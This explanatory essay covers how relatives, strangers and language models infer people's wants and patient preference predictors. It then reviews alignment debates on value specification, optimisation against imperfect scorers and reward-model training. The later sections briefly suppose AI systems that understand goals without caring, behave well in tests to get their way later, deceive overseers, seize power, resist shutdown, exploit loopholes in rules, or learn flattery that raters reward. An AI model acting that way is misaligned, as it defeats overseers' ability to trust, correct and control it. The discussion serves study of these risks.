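Doctors often ask a relative to decide for a patient who can no longer communicate. They usually tell the relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgement. To test whether relatives can do this, researchers describe an imaginary illness to a patient who is well enough to answer and ask which treatments she would want. Separately, they ask her relative to predict her answers. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision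 makers* (2006). Across 2,595 pairs, the relatives and other decision-makers were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or if the two had discussed her wishes.

Relatives predict patients' wishes better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But in 2000 William Smucker and colleagues found that assuming each patient wanted what most patients want worked about as well as asking the people patients had chosen to decide for them. After forty years of marriage, a wife knows many ways her husband differs from most men, but little of that knowledge seems to help her predict whether he would want a feeding tube after a stroke.

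Patients may not know what they would want. In these studies, they often have to judge conditions they have never experienced, and some would answer differently a year later, which limits how reliably anyone can predict their answers.

### Friends, spouses and strangers

The psychologist William Ickes measures how well people read each other's thoughts in ordinary conversation, using a method he explained in an interview with Bye (2011). His team films two people talking. Each person then watches the recording alone, pauses it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Each then watches it again, pausing where the other person did, and guesses what the other was thinking. The researchers score how closely the guesses match what the other person had written, from 0 to 100.

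People who rely only on the general theme of the conversation and on stereotypes score about 5. Strangers who have just talked average about 20, and close friends about 30. Married couples score the same as close friends or slightly higher. Scores above 60 are very rare, partly because people don't say everything they think. Ickes also suspects that evolution kept people from reading minds perfectly, because someone fully aware of everybody's needs might neglect their own children, but he doesn't know how to test this.

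Motivation and attitude affect the scores. Men did worse than women, but caught up when the researchers paid them for accuracy. In another study, husbands watched recordings of a woman telling a therapist about problems in her marriage. When she was most upset, men who abused their own wives reported contempt, while other men reported sympathy. The abusive men also read her less accurately. This fits Armstrong's suggestion that dehumanising people damages our understanding of them as well as our feeling for them. However, the abusive men also believed that women constantly have critical thoughts about men, and that belief alone would have led them to guess wrongly.

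*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining yourself in another person's place helps you judge that person more accurately. In tests that included reading faces, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's tastes, accuracy did not consistently improve and, if anything, declined slightly. About two-thirds of the people surveyed expected it to improve.

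The last experiment involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with each of 20 statements. Someone guessing at random would get about three exactly right.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used whatever strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
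| Spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if living it | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking people worked far better than imagining their views, but predictors who asked about only half the statements improved only on that half. Nearly all predictors were overconfident, and the more confident ones were not noticeably more accurate.

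These results don't refute the theory that people understand others by simulating them, because the couples who received no special instructions may have been simulating each other anyway. The results suggest that a machine unable to imagine being human could partly compensate by asking questions. *Through a looking glass darkly* also recommends asking directly as the most widely effective method. But asking works best when people know the answer better than anyone else, as they do with their own opinions. A drunk guest may say he can drive when he can't.

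### Lives that look worse from outside

People can also be wrong about how good someone's life is. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for a 1999 study, and 54 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. In a 2021 survey of 714 American doctors, Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues found that 82 percent thought people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than others. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since people without disabilities may rate their lives even higher.

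In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues had kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people record their moods on handheld computers several times a day for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people, although healthy people had expected them to be. Healthy people seem to imagine the hours attached to a machine and forget that patients get used to it.

A hedonist might conclude that dialysis does the patients little harm beyond its effect on how long they live. Others would disagree, because most of the patients presumably want working kidneys very much and people can get used to things that are bad for them.

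The same mistake raises a problem for the studies of relatives. A healthy woman may say that she would refuse treatment if she could never walk again, because she underestimates how good that life would be. The studies score relatives on whether they predict her answer. A relative who says she would want treatment, because she would come to enjoy her life, is therefore marked wrong but may understand her interests better than she does.

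### Models that expect people to be sensible

Language models also misjudge people, in one respect the same way people do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models on predicting what people would choose and on inferring what people wanted from their choices.

The first task used gambles. Under the simplest theory of rational choice, a gambler should take the option with the highest expected value, or average payout, but people often don't. In an example from 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but four out of five people preferred the certain amount.

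Liu and colleagues used 9,831 problems of this sort, each already answered by at least 15 people. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rule of taking the higher expected value. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94. The correlation was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, the smallest model tested, so the more capable model predicted more rational choices.

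Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but no more accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to real human choices than its predictions of what humans would choose.

For the second task, Liu and colleagues adapted an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues. The models saw 47 choices between groups of candies, always including one particular candy, and ranked the choices by how strongly they suggested that the chooser liked it. Someone who takes that candy instead of two others probably likes it more than someone who was offered nothing else. In another version, electric shocks replaced the candies. Taking one shock to avoid two is weak evidence of how someone feels about that shock.

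The table gives GPT-4o's correlations when it reasoned step by step. The rational model is expected value for the gambles and the best-fitting model of rational choice for the other tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o with the rational model | People with the rational model | GPT-4o with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting gambles | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Reading wants from candies | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
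| Reading wants from shocks | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

People don't choose entirely rationally, but they interpret other people's choices almost as if everyone did. GPT-4o had apparently learned how people think others choose rather than how they actually choose. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because writers and editors remove mistakes from much of the text used in training.

The candy result bears on whether models separate wants from mistakes as people do. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observers can't infer wants from behaviour without an assumption about how people choose. Someone who assumed that people always pick what they hate would rank the candy choices in reverse. GPT-4o ranked them almost exactly as people did, so in this task it used the same assumption people use, that people tend to pick what they like. Nobody had programmed that assumption in as a formula,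 so the result supports Byrnes's view that a system can learn it from examples.

But the choosers in the candy task know what is on offer, and nothing suggests that they are tempted or misinformed. A high score therefore shows only that a model can infer what people want from sensible choices. A helper also has to notice when a choice isn't sensible, and the gamble results suggest that these models underestimated how often people make such choices. Suppose a man spends $20 a week on lottery tickets. An observer convinced that he is rational must conclude that the tickets are worth at least $20 to him, perhaps because he enjoys hoping to win. Someone who knows that people overestimate tiny chances will also consider that he may have misjudged the odds.

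However, the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 doesn't measure how often people make mistakes. Someone who takes the certain 3,000 pounds may simply dislike risk, which most people would call a preference, so it isn't clear which departures from the theory are errors. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict which gambles others would choose. They cite earlier research in which people underestimated how much others cared about risk, so human predictors may share some of GPT-4o's error.

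All five models are more than two years old. Newer models have done well on a different kind of test. GPT-5.4, for example, usually identified which of two life stories most Americans would prefer. This test requires knowing what people commonly want, but not working out whether a particular person has made a mistake.

### Stories and strategy games

Most tests of theory of mind in language models have used short stories like the one about Sally and Anne. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often match or beat people on these stories but have failed when researchers made simple changes. In 2023, for example, Tomer Ullman used a story about a woman who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still said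 she would expect chocolate, although she could now see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the example shows why a right answer to a familiar story is weak evidence of understanding.

Sohail and colleagues therefore had models play games in which they had to keep adjusting to an opponent. In each round of the inspection game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk, and an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when he doesn't. In this experiment, the employer was a program that took into account the employee's attempts to outguess it, so a good player had to consider how each choice would change the program's predictions.

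Over 150 rounds, 67 people averaged 0.55 points per round. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, averaged 0.53, which was not significantly different. The older GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time and averaged 0.37. When the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it averaged 0.56, about as well as people did.

In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against programs at three levels of sophistication. As the programs became more sophisticated, GPT-5 did better and people did slightly worse. But people had at most three seconds to choose and thought they were playing another person. GPT-5's advantage may partly reflect more thorough calculation or a particular ability to predict programs.

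Judging what is good for someone is a different task from predicting what they will do. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules settle what the opponent wants, so a player only has to predict the next move. A player who did this perfectly would win every round, at the opponent's expense. The host at the party can easily predict that her guest will drive off if he gets his keys, but she has to judge whether that would be good for him.

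### A month of small talk

A system that chats with someone for weeks could learn more about that person than it could from any game. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people talk to a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to behave like a curious friend and didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, about things like work, video games and Thai food.

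Participants also completed a standard questionnaire of 57 items on 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. A language model filled in the same questionnaire for each participant, using only their chats. Its estimates correlated with people's own answers at about 0.58. On a six-point scale, 30 percent of the estimates matched exactly and 64 percent were within one point. Random guessing would match exactly about 17 percent of the time, so the model's estimates were better than chance but far from accurate.

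The model made some errors by treating silence as indifference. One man had rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. When he read the explanation, he began to agree with the model, saying he just didn't think about it. Another man had rated nature 6, but the model gave it 2. He had talked about meditation and expected the model to infer from this that he cared about nature. A close friend might have made the connection or asked him.

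The first man's reaction also shows that agreement after the fact is poor evidence of accuracy, because a fluent explanation can change what people believe about themselves. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought a chart based on their own answers represented them better than the model's chart, yet 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues distinguish how well people feel a system understands them from how well it does, and warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses apparent understanding to mislead someone.

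The participants' own questionnaire answers are also an imperfect standard for judging the model. One woman realised she had misread some questions. Another, who is Korean, thought that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale and that the model's stronger answers might be closer to her real views. All the participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, so the results may not apply to people who live or talk differently.

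### Predicting a patient's choice

Relatives correctly predict what a patient would choose only about two-thirds of the time, so some researchers want software to help them. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate an unconscious patient's choice from the choices of similar patients. Brian Earp and others later proposed a personalised version called the P4, a language model that would be given extra training on the patient's own emails, posts, browsing history and other records.

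*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng) reports that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between treatments with 70.5 percent accuracy, and calls this comparable to surrogate decision-makers. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent when the model had seen five of a patient's earlier answers to 64 percent when it had seen ten, then levelled off. Reed and Ozdemir describe what appears to be the same project in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*. The 50 "patients" were synthetic, built from real people's choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost.

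The comparison with relatives favors the model, which had seen each patient's answers to very similar questions. Relatives in the usual studies don't get such examples. Synthetic patients may also be more consistent than real ones.

Other models have made poor use of examples. *Who Gets the Kidney?* also tested whether showing language models 20 of a person's earlier moral decisions helped them predict that person's later ones. The examples made little or no difference. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82 percent of the time, or 76 percent when people could also say they were undecided, so the examples contained much information about the person that the language models didn't use.

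A team developing a P4 reports on the National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page that its early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 percent of the time. That doesn't show by itself that the prototype predicts better than relatives do, because the 68 percent figure for relatives comes from different people answering different questions. A fair comparison would have relatives and software predict the same people's answers to the same questions.

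### Objections to the predictors

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 is unnecessary if a patient's records contain clear evidence of what she would want, because her family and doctors can read it themselves. They will also know when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, much of which is lost when the model is trained. If the records contain no such evidence, the model's answer is based on what people in general tend to say but is written in her voice, so her family may mistake a guess for knowledge of her. Marchegiani suggests software that searches the records and shows the family her own words, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

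This search tool is sensible, but the dilemma leaves out much useful evidence. A woman may never have written about ventilators, yet her messages may show that she hated being washed by a nurse after an operation, put up with great pain to attend her son's wedding, and visited a paralysed friend every week. None of these facts settles whether she would want a ventilator, but together they are evidence about her in particular. People infer one value from others all the time, as de Font-Reaulx's scorpion example shows. Marchegiani could reply that relatives can make this inference once they have the passages, but it would take an experiment to find out whether they would make it better than a model.

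The experiment with couples gives some reason to expect the search tool to help, since predictors improved after getting new information. But they improved only on the statements they had asked about, and relatives who had already discussed treatment with the patient did no better than others. The tool may therefore be most useful when the patient wrote about a decision very similar to the one her family faces.

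Marchegiani also summarises other critics. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that a model can give different answers depending on how someone words the question, which is alarming if one wording leads to withdrawing life support. Mertes argues that such systems can only make predictions about groups, even if the predictions sound personal. Rzepiński and colleagues object that people express many preferences through tone and gesture, which written records leave out.

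Defenders of the P4 cite work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who gave models long interviews with people and had them predict those people's survey answers. Marchegiani gives the models' accuracy as 84 percent but doubts that a P4 would do as well, because the interviews fit in the model's prompt and the years of emails a P4 would use wouldn't. The 2024 version of Park's paper measured accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, which was about 81 percent of the time. This is a better standard than perfect agreement, and studies of relatives could also use it.

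Another objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate predictor. Patients sometimes work out what matters to them by making the decision, as Chang thinks people do when they commit to one side of a hard choice, and a prediction can't do that for them. But an unconscious patient can't decide either, and the practical alternative is a relative's prediction. The objection is stronger against using the software while the patient can still talk, or against treating it as a reason not to ask her what she wants before she loses consciousness.

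In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), including Rid and Wendler, defend the idea of predicting patients' preferences against its critics. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that patients strongly supported predictors in earlier research. It also examined the views of people who had made medical decisions for someone else, which its subtitle sums up as "Good Idea, But I Should Decide How They Are Used". *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) is more sceptical about the race to build ever more complex predictors and argues that they must be clinically relevant.

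Leaving the final decision to relatives is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The man in the chatbot study doubted his own answer about himself after reading a plausible explanation. A tired daughter could easily doubt what she knows about her father when the output of an AI system that writes exactly like him contradicts it.

### What counts as a right answer

All these tests need an answer key, and researchers have nearly always used what people chose, said or felt. Someone can therefore do well on any of these tests without judging interests well.

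| Test | What counts as right | Who could score well and still misjudge interests |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment choices | What the patient says about an imagined illness | A relative who shares her exaggerated fear of disability |
| Thoughts during a conversation | What the other person wrote down | A con artist |
| Choices between candies | What other people infer | An observer who thinks every choice is sensible |
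| Strategy games | Points won | A cheat who studies his victims |
| Values inferred from chats | The person's own questionnaire | A friend who believes everything he says about himself |

Tests of medical advice can have the same gap. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) has GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models recommend treatment with or without a statement of the patient's values, such as caring more about quality of life than about living longer. It records separately whether the model acknowledges those values and whether it reports that they influenced its recommendation. Recording both is useful because a model can repeat a patient's wishes and then ignore them. But if a patient prefers fewer side effects only because she has overestimated how bad they are, a model that simply follows her preference will look responsive and may still give her bad advice.

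A better test would check how people's lives go after they follow the advice. In an experiment Steven Levitt published in 2021, thousands of people who couldn't decide whether to make a major change, such as leaving a job or a partner, tossed a coin for advice. Those whose toss came up in favor of the change were more likely to make it, and reported being happier six months later. In a similar experiment, friends and AI systems could read each person's account before the toss and predict who would benefit from the change. Because the advice is random, researchers could then check whether being advised to change helped those people more than the others.

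Such a test would still measure only reported happiness, and most theories of a good life include more than that. It would also work only for decisions that are close enough to leave to chance. An ethics committee would not, for example, let researchers decide by coin toss whether the drunk guest gets the keys.

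## The dispute over whether a machine that knows our values solves the specification problem

Language models now agree with people about many everyday cases, such as what to do about a drunk guest's car keys. Some researchers think this largely solves the specification problem, because a programmer can ask a model what is good instead of writing it down. Others reply that getting a machine to know what is good was never the hard part. The disagreement goes back to a story about a wish.

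### The burning building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2007. He asks readers to imagine that they are in a wheelchair outside a burning building and their elderly mother is trapped inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The device isn't intelligent and doesn't take instructions in English, so they show it a photograph of their mother and set it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

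The pump has a regret button and avoids futures in which anyone presses it, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it. If the user forbids explosions, their mother falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck, and forbidding falls would lead to some other disaster. People reject the explosion because they foresee that it would kill her. A ban on explosions gives the pump the result of that one judgement, but not the ability to judge other outcomes.

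Wishing for her to be alive isn't enough either. Most people would rather she came out unhurt than badly burned, and was rescued by a fireman than by a terrifying purple monster. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a neighbour, and they might hesitate over a convicted murderer. Yudkowsky concludes that these judgements are finite in number, since brains are finite, but don't reduce to any single value such as happiness, so there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

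Yudkowsky supports this with examples rather than a proof. They show convincingly that distance from a building is a terrible measure of whether someone has been rescued. They are weaker evidence that a safe wish must include all of morality, because most of the disasters involve death or injury, and a short list of harms would rule those out. Yudkowsky answers that a more powerful device would find outcomes nobody had thought to list. Wishes sound safer than they are because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building.

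### A genie that understands

The pump is stupid, but an intelligent machine would know what the user meant. Some people therefore argued that dangerous misunderstandings are impossible, because a machine that can't understand "be friendly" is too stupid to threaten anyone, and people can simply tell a cleverer machine to be friendly. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied in his 2013 post "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" that a machine could understand exactly what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it. Similarly, people understand that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway.

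Bensinger objects to the idea that programmers could tell the machine to adopt their intended goal once it could understand that goal. He argues that they would have to build this instruction into an early version that couldn't yet understand it. By the time the machine could explain what they should have written, it would already have a goal and no reason to change it.

This argument depends on the machine getting its goal before it understands people. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, a commenter pointed out that language models reverse that order. They understood a good deal about human values well before they were powerful enough to be very dangerous, so developers can use that understanding while still shaping a system's behaviour. The commenter added that this doesn't remove the risk, because a system could produce the right behaviour by caring, by deceiving people or in some more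 detached way.

### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic because of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. A machine can understand human values without helping anyone to specify them, because it may lie or stay silent.
2. Specifying them takes a legible function, which people can ask about any outcome and which scores it roughly as an ordinary person would.
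3. Yudkowsky, his colleague Nate Soares and others at MIRI said that producing such a function would be hard, and gave this as one reason why AI alignment is hard.
4. GPT-4 tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, and it does so openly when asked.
5. This part of the problem was therefore easier than they had said.

His argument depends on keeping three things apart, which the robot holding the drunk guest's keys can illustrate.

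| | What the robot would have | What Barnett says about GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Knowledge that driving would be bad for the guest | It has this, and MIRI never thought that advanced AI would lack it |
| A legible function | A low score, on request, for any plan that ends with the guest driving | It supplies this about as well as an average person |
| Pursuit | A tendency to choose plans that score well | It usually does what users mean, but this doesn't show that it cares about maximising human value |

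Barnett has good evidence for the third step. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect any near-future model to make the broom's mistake.

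A defender of MIRI replied that the broom was meant to show how hard it is to turn even a small task into a ranking of all possible outcomes that a machine can safely maximise, not that a machine would misunderstand the word "fill". A broom whose only goal is a full cauldron, for example, has a reason to keep pouring in case it has misjudged the level.

### Which replies meet the argument

Yudkowsky's main reply is that he never doubted that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, would understand people. He says that in 2007 he would have found it obvious that such a machine could predict what people would say about the woman in the burning building. His story was about how much information has to get into a system's goals, which is why he used a pump instead of an AI. As an illustration, he puts the amount at 13,333 bits, the information in that many answers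 to yes-or-no questions. A machine could have all those bits among its beliefs without having them among its goals.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the 2007 essay predicted that AI would lack common sense, but it doesn't answer Barnett, who had said from the start that MIRI made no such prediction. His claim was about the legible function, which could make the goal much shorter. The model already contains the 13,333 bits, so the programmer only has to add an instruction to choose whatever the model rates highly.

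A critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a model can process the whole situation and answer as often as needed. They are right about speed and context, but by Barnett's own account the model's moral judgement is only about as good as the stranger's.

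Soares accepts that GPT-4 knows what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he denies that answering such questions identifies a goal that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as far as it could. He doesn't think ordinary people can state such a goal directly either. Careful people might do it indirectly, by defining the goal as whatever humans would conclude after long reflection. If they relied on a language model's idea of human reflection instead, small flaws in that idea could grow into large differences in the result. Soares adds that choosing the goal is less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the difficulty is getting a machine to pursue any chosen goal.

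Barnett asked Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that people can do but models won't be able to do by 2028. Soares predicted that the next models, if trained only on text written up to 1990, would not come up with indirect proposals of this kind by themselves. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only loosely.

MIRI's defenders also argued that machines might learn facts more easily than goals, because false beliefs make a machine's predictions fail, while bad goals need not. A critic answered that developers can make training penalise bad choices just as much as false beliefs. The defenders replied that a machine with some other goal would score just as well in training if it expected good behaviour to serve that goal. Only experiments on how training shapes a machine's goals can show how often this happens.

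Another commenter thought that Barnett and Yudkowsky meant different things by "human values". In this reading, Barnett meant what people say they value or say they would do in a given situation. Yudkowsky meant what people would want if they knew more, were wiser and had thought things through, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition. Asking GPT-4 reveals what people say they value, but discovering what they would want under those ideal conditions might take new moral ideas and long argument, much as science does. The commenter wasn't sure that coherent extrapolated volition is even a coherent notion.

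The distinction explains much of the dispute, but it doesn't refute Barnett. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had recommended first building AI for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without hurting anyone, and had expected even those to be very hard to specify. Everyday judgements are far more useful for limited tasks than for running the universe. For example, looking after a drunk guest until morning doesn't require knowing what humanity would value after ten thousand years of reflection.

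Barnett is therefore right that MIRI described an everyday scoring function as hard to get and that language models now provide one. Soares's reply can still be correct, because a function good enough for answering questions may not be good enough to maximise.

### How search finds a scorer's errors

The remaining disagreement is about whether a scorer that agrees with people on ordinary cases is good enough when a powerful system looks for the highest-scoring outcome. Suppose a robot draws up plans for the drunk guest's night, and a scorer rates each plan out of 100. The scorer rates 999 plans in every 1,000 exactly as a sensible person would, but it rates the other plan, which is harmful, above all the good ones. For example, it might give full marks to secretly sedating the guest, because he would be safe, quiet and off the road.

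The more plans the robot considers before choosing the one with the highest score, the more likely it is to find one of these mistakes. If it considers *n* randomly chosen plans, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Plans considered | Chance that the robot chooses a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The scorer is equally accurate in every row. A person who tested it on a few dozen ordinary plans would probably find no mistakes, but a robot that searched 10,000 plans would almost certainly act on a mistake.

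The result depends on the mistakes being large. If the scorer is never wrong by more than 3 points in either direction, the best plan scores at most 3 points below its true value. The robot chooses a plan that scores at least as high, and that plan is worth at most 3 points less than its score. The robot therefore loses at most 6 points compared with the best plan, however long it searches. This limit depends on the largest error among the plans the robot can reach, whereas tests on ordinary cases mostly measure the average error on plans that people have already thought of.

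Image classifiers show that learned concepts can contain large errors of this kind. Someone who searches for the right faint pattern can add it to a picture of an apple and make the classifier label it a toaster. Training can make the remaining errors more like people's own, which the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional debate about AI alignment, counts as progress. But such errors could also be harder to catch, because a harmful plan could look good to both the scorer and the person checking its work.

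Another remedy is to search less hard. One commenter on Yudkowsky's story pointed out that firefighters carry people out of burning buildings far more often than buildings explode and throw them out. The pump would cause an explosion only if its settings favoured distance strongly enough to outweigh this. A "quantilizer" uses the same idea. It generates plans that people might ordinarily make, then picks one at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth. In the example above, all the harmful plans would be in that tenth, so the robot would choose one about 1 percent of the time, however many plans it considered. But a quantilizer would seldom do much better than people already do, and people want powerful AI largely for problems they can't solve themselves.

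*Alignment will happen by default* is more optimistic, observing that as developers have put models under increasing training pressure, the models have become smarter while remaining "really nice and somewhat naive". This is relevant evidence because training is a search for behaviour that scores well. But a scorer that is right about ordinary cases would produce nice behaviour in those cases even if it had serious errors elsewhere.

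Barnett asked Yudkowsky how capable AI would have to become before these problems appeared. He suggested two observations that might count against Yudkowsky's view. One is a model that does remote jobs and pursues goals over several months about as well as a top 1 percent human, but still follows instructions as intended and lets people shut it down. The other is AI that speeds up science so much that shops sell strawberries that are identical cell for cell, while humanity survives. The question was fair, because a theory that predicts trouble only at some unstated level of ability is very hard to test.

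### How exactly a machine must share human values

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplements that a machine with most human values would not necessarily create most of a good future. To illustrate this, one supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, describes a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty, and so might repeat the same "best" day forever. They don't expect this to happen, since engineers who could get that close to human values could probably fix the rest.

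They also consider an AI with millions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". Even a billionth of the universe would be plenty for humanity. But the AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for everyone's death. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences could also distort this one. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they could, and an AI that liked having humans around might similarly want to alter humans.

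A present-day language model would probably recognise all these outcomes as bad if asked. The examples therefore show how a machine's own preference could differ from what people meant by the words, even if the machine knew what they meant. They don't show that a good scoring function is out of reach. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that designers needn't list every human value, because in principle they could build a machine that wants to do what people mean, but they think current training methods are far too crude for this.

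They also don't expect kindness to appear by luck. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement, they suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as templates, and that this is why people wince at someone else's pain. An AI in training has no human-like brain to use as a template, so it must learn about people from scratch. The template idea resembles Armstrong's account of how people read one another, but here they use it to explain why people care about one another.

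In an essay replying to the book, Carlsmith accepts much of this. He agrees that slightly wrong values could lead to a nearly worthless future if a machine pursued them over the long term with extreme force. But he doesn't think anyone should build a machine to run the future. He thinks even one with perfect values would probably take control from people to act on them. He wants AI that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" options, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown. He thinks this requires a less exact match with human values.

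Carlsmith compares two tasks for an image model. To recognise cats in new photographs, it needs a roughly correct concept of a cat. To produce the most cat-like image possible, it may need a much better one, because it will take anything odd about its concept to an extreme. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting rogue options is more like recognising cats. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

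Carlsmith calls a machine's slightly inhuman idea of honesty "schmonesty". It might match the human idea throughout training but differ in some strange cases. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares show mainly that the machine's behaviour will be imperfect somewhere, when the important question is whether the difference leads to a disaster in a situation the machine actually meets. He is also somewhat hopeful that the machine's concepts will be close to human ones, because models learn about honesty and helpfulness from human text early in training. Evolution couldn't aim people at spreading their genes in the same way, since for most of human history nobody had a concept of genetic fitness.

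His distinction is useful, but a search can also find gaps in a rule against bad plans. If a robot must get the guest home by midnight and its rule misses one in 1,000 of the plans it should forbid, a search through 10,000 such plans will find about ten that the robot can use. Carlsmith discusses this problem as "nearest unblocked neighbor". A machine that can't lie, for instance, may find a misleading statement that doesn't count as a lie. He admits that the problem will arise, because companies will want AI that pursues long-term results such as profit. Making the rules absolute wouldn't solve it, and he expects very strict rules would make a machine too cautious to be useful.

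Rules still have an advantage over a score to maximise, because designers can set them to err on the safe side. A robot that wrongly rejects a harmless plan can usually find another or ask the host. Designers can also give the robot fewer dangerous options to begin with, for example by keeping it away from the medicine cabinet.

Carlsmith is mainly hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, which people can still test and restrict. He worries that a machine might behave well in tests to get its way later, and he admits that the stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict what it will do in new situations. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent machines with motives that nobody understands, and he wants to use earlier systems to help find an alternative.

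## How understanding is carried into what a machine pursues

Barnett and his critics agree that a machine can know what is good for people without pursuing it, so developers have to connect the two during training. Most chatbot developers began by asking people which answers they liked.

### Training on ratings

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a passage in any plausible way, whether or not this helps anybody. To make it useful, developers show people two of its answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to give every answer a score *r* that fits those choices:

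*P*(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two answers with the same score each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the chance to 73 percent, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The developers then have the language model write many answers and adjust it so that high-scoring ones become more likely. They usually add a penalty for drifting far from how it wrote before, because a model optimized too strongly for the score learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

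With *β* set to 1 and only two options, this is the formula that predicted whether a woman would walk past the nearer café. It also assumes that people tend to pick what is better and that their errors are random. Random errors cancel out over many ratings, but if most raters make the same error, the reward model treats that error as quality.

Suppose a man asks whether to put his savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer is that the plan is bold and inspiring. The other is a warning that he could lose everything, with a question about how long he could manage without the money. If 73 percent of raters prefer the first answer, it scores 1 point higher, and a million more ratings in the same proportion wouldn't change that lead. The raters spend a minute or two on the answers and never learn what happened to the savings. The score therefore measures their immediate reactions, even though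 the man's interest depends mostly on what happens to him later.

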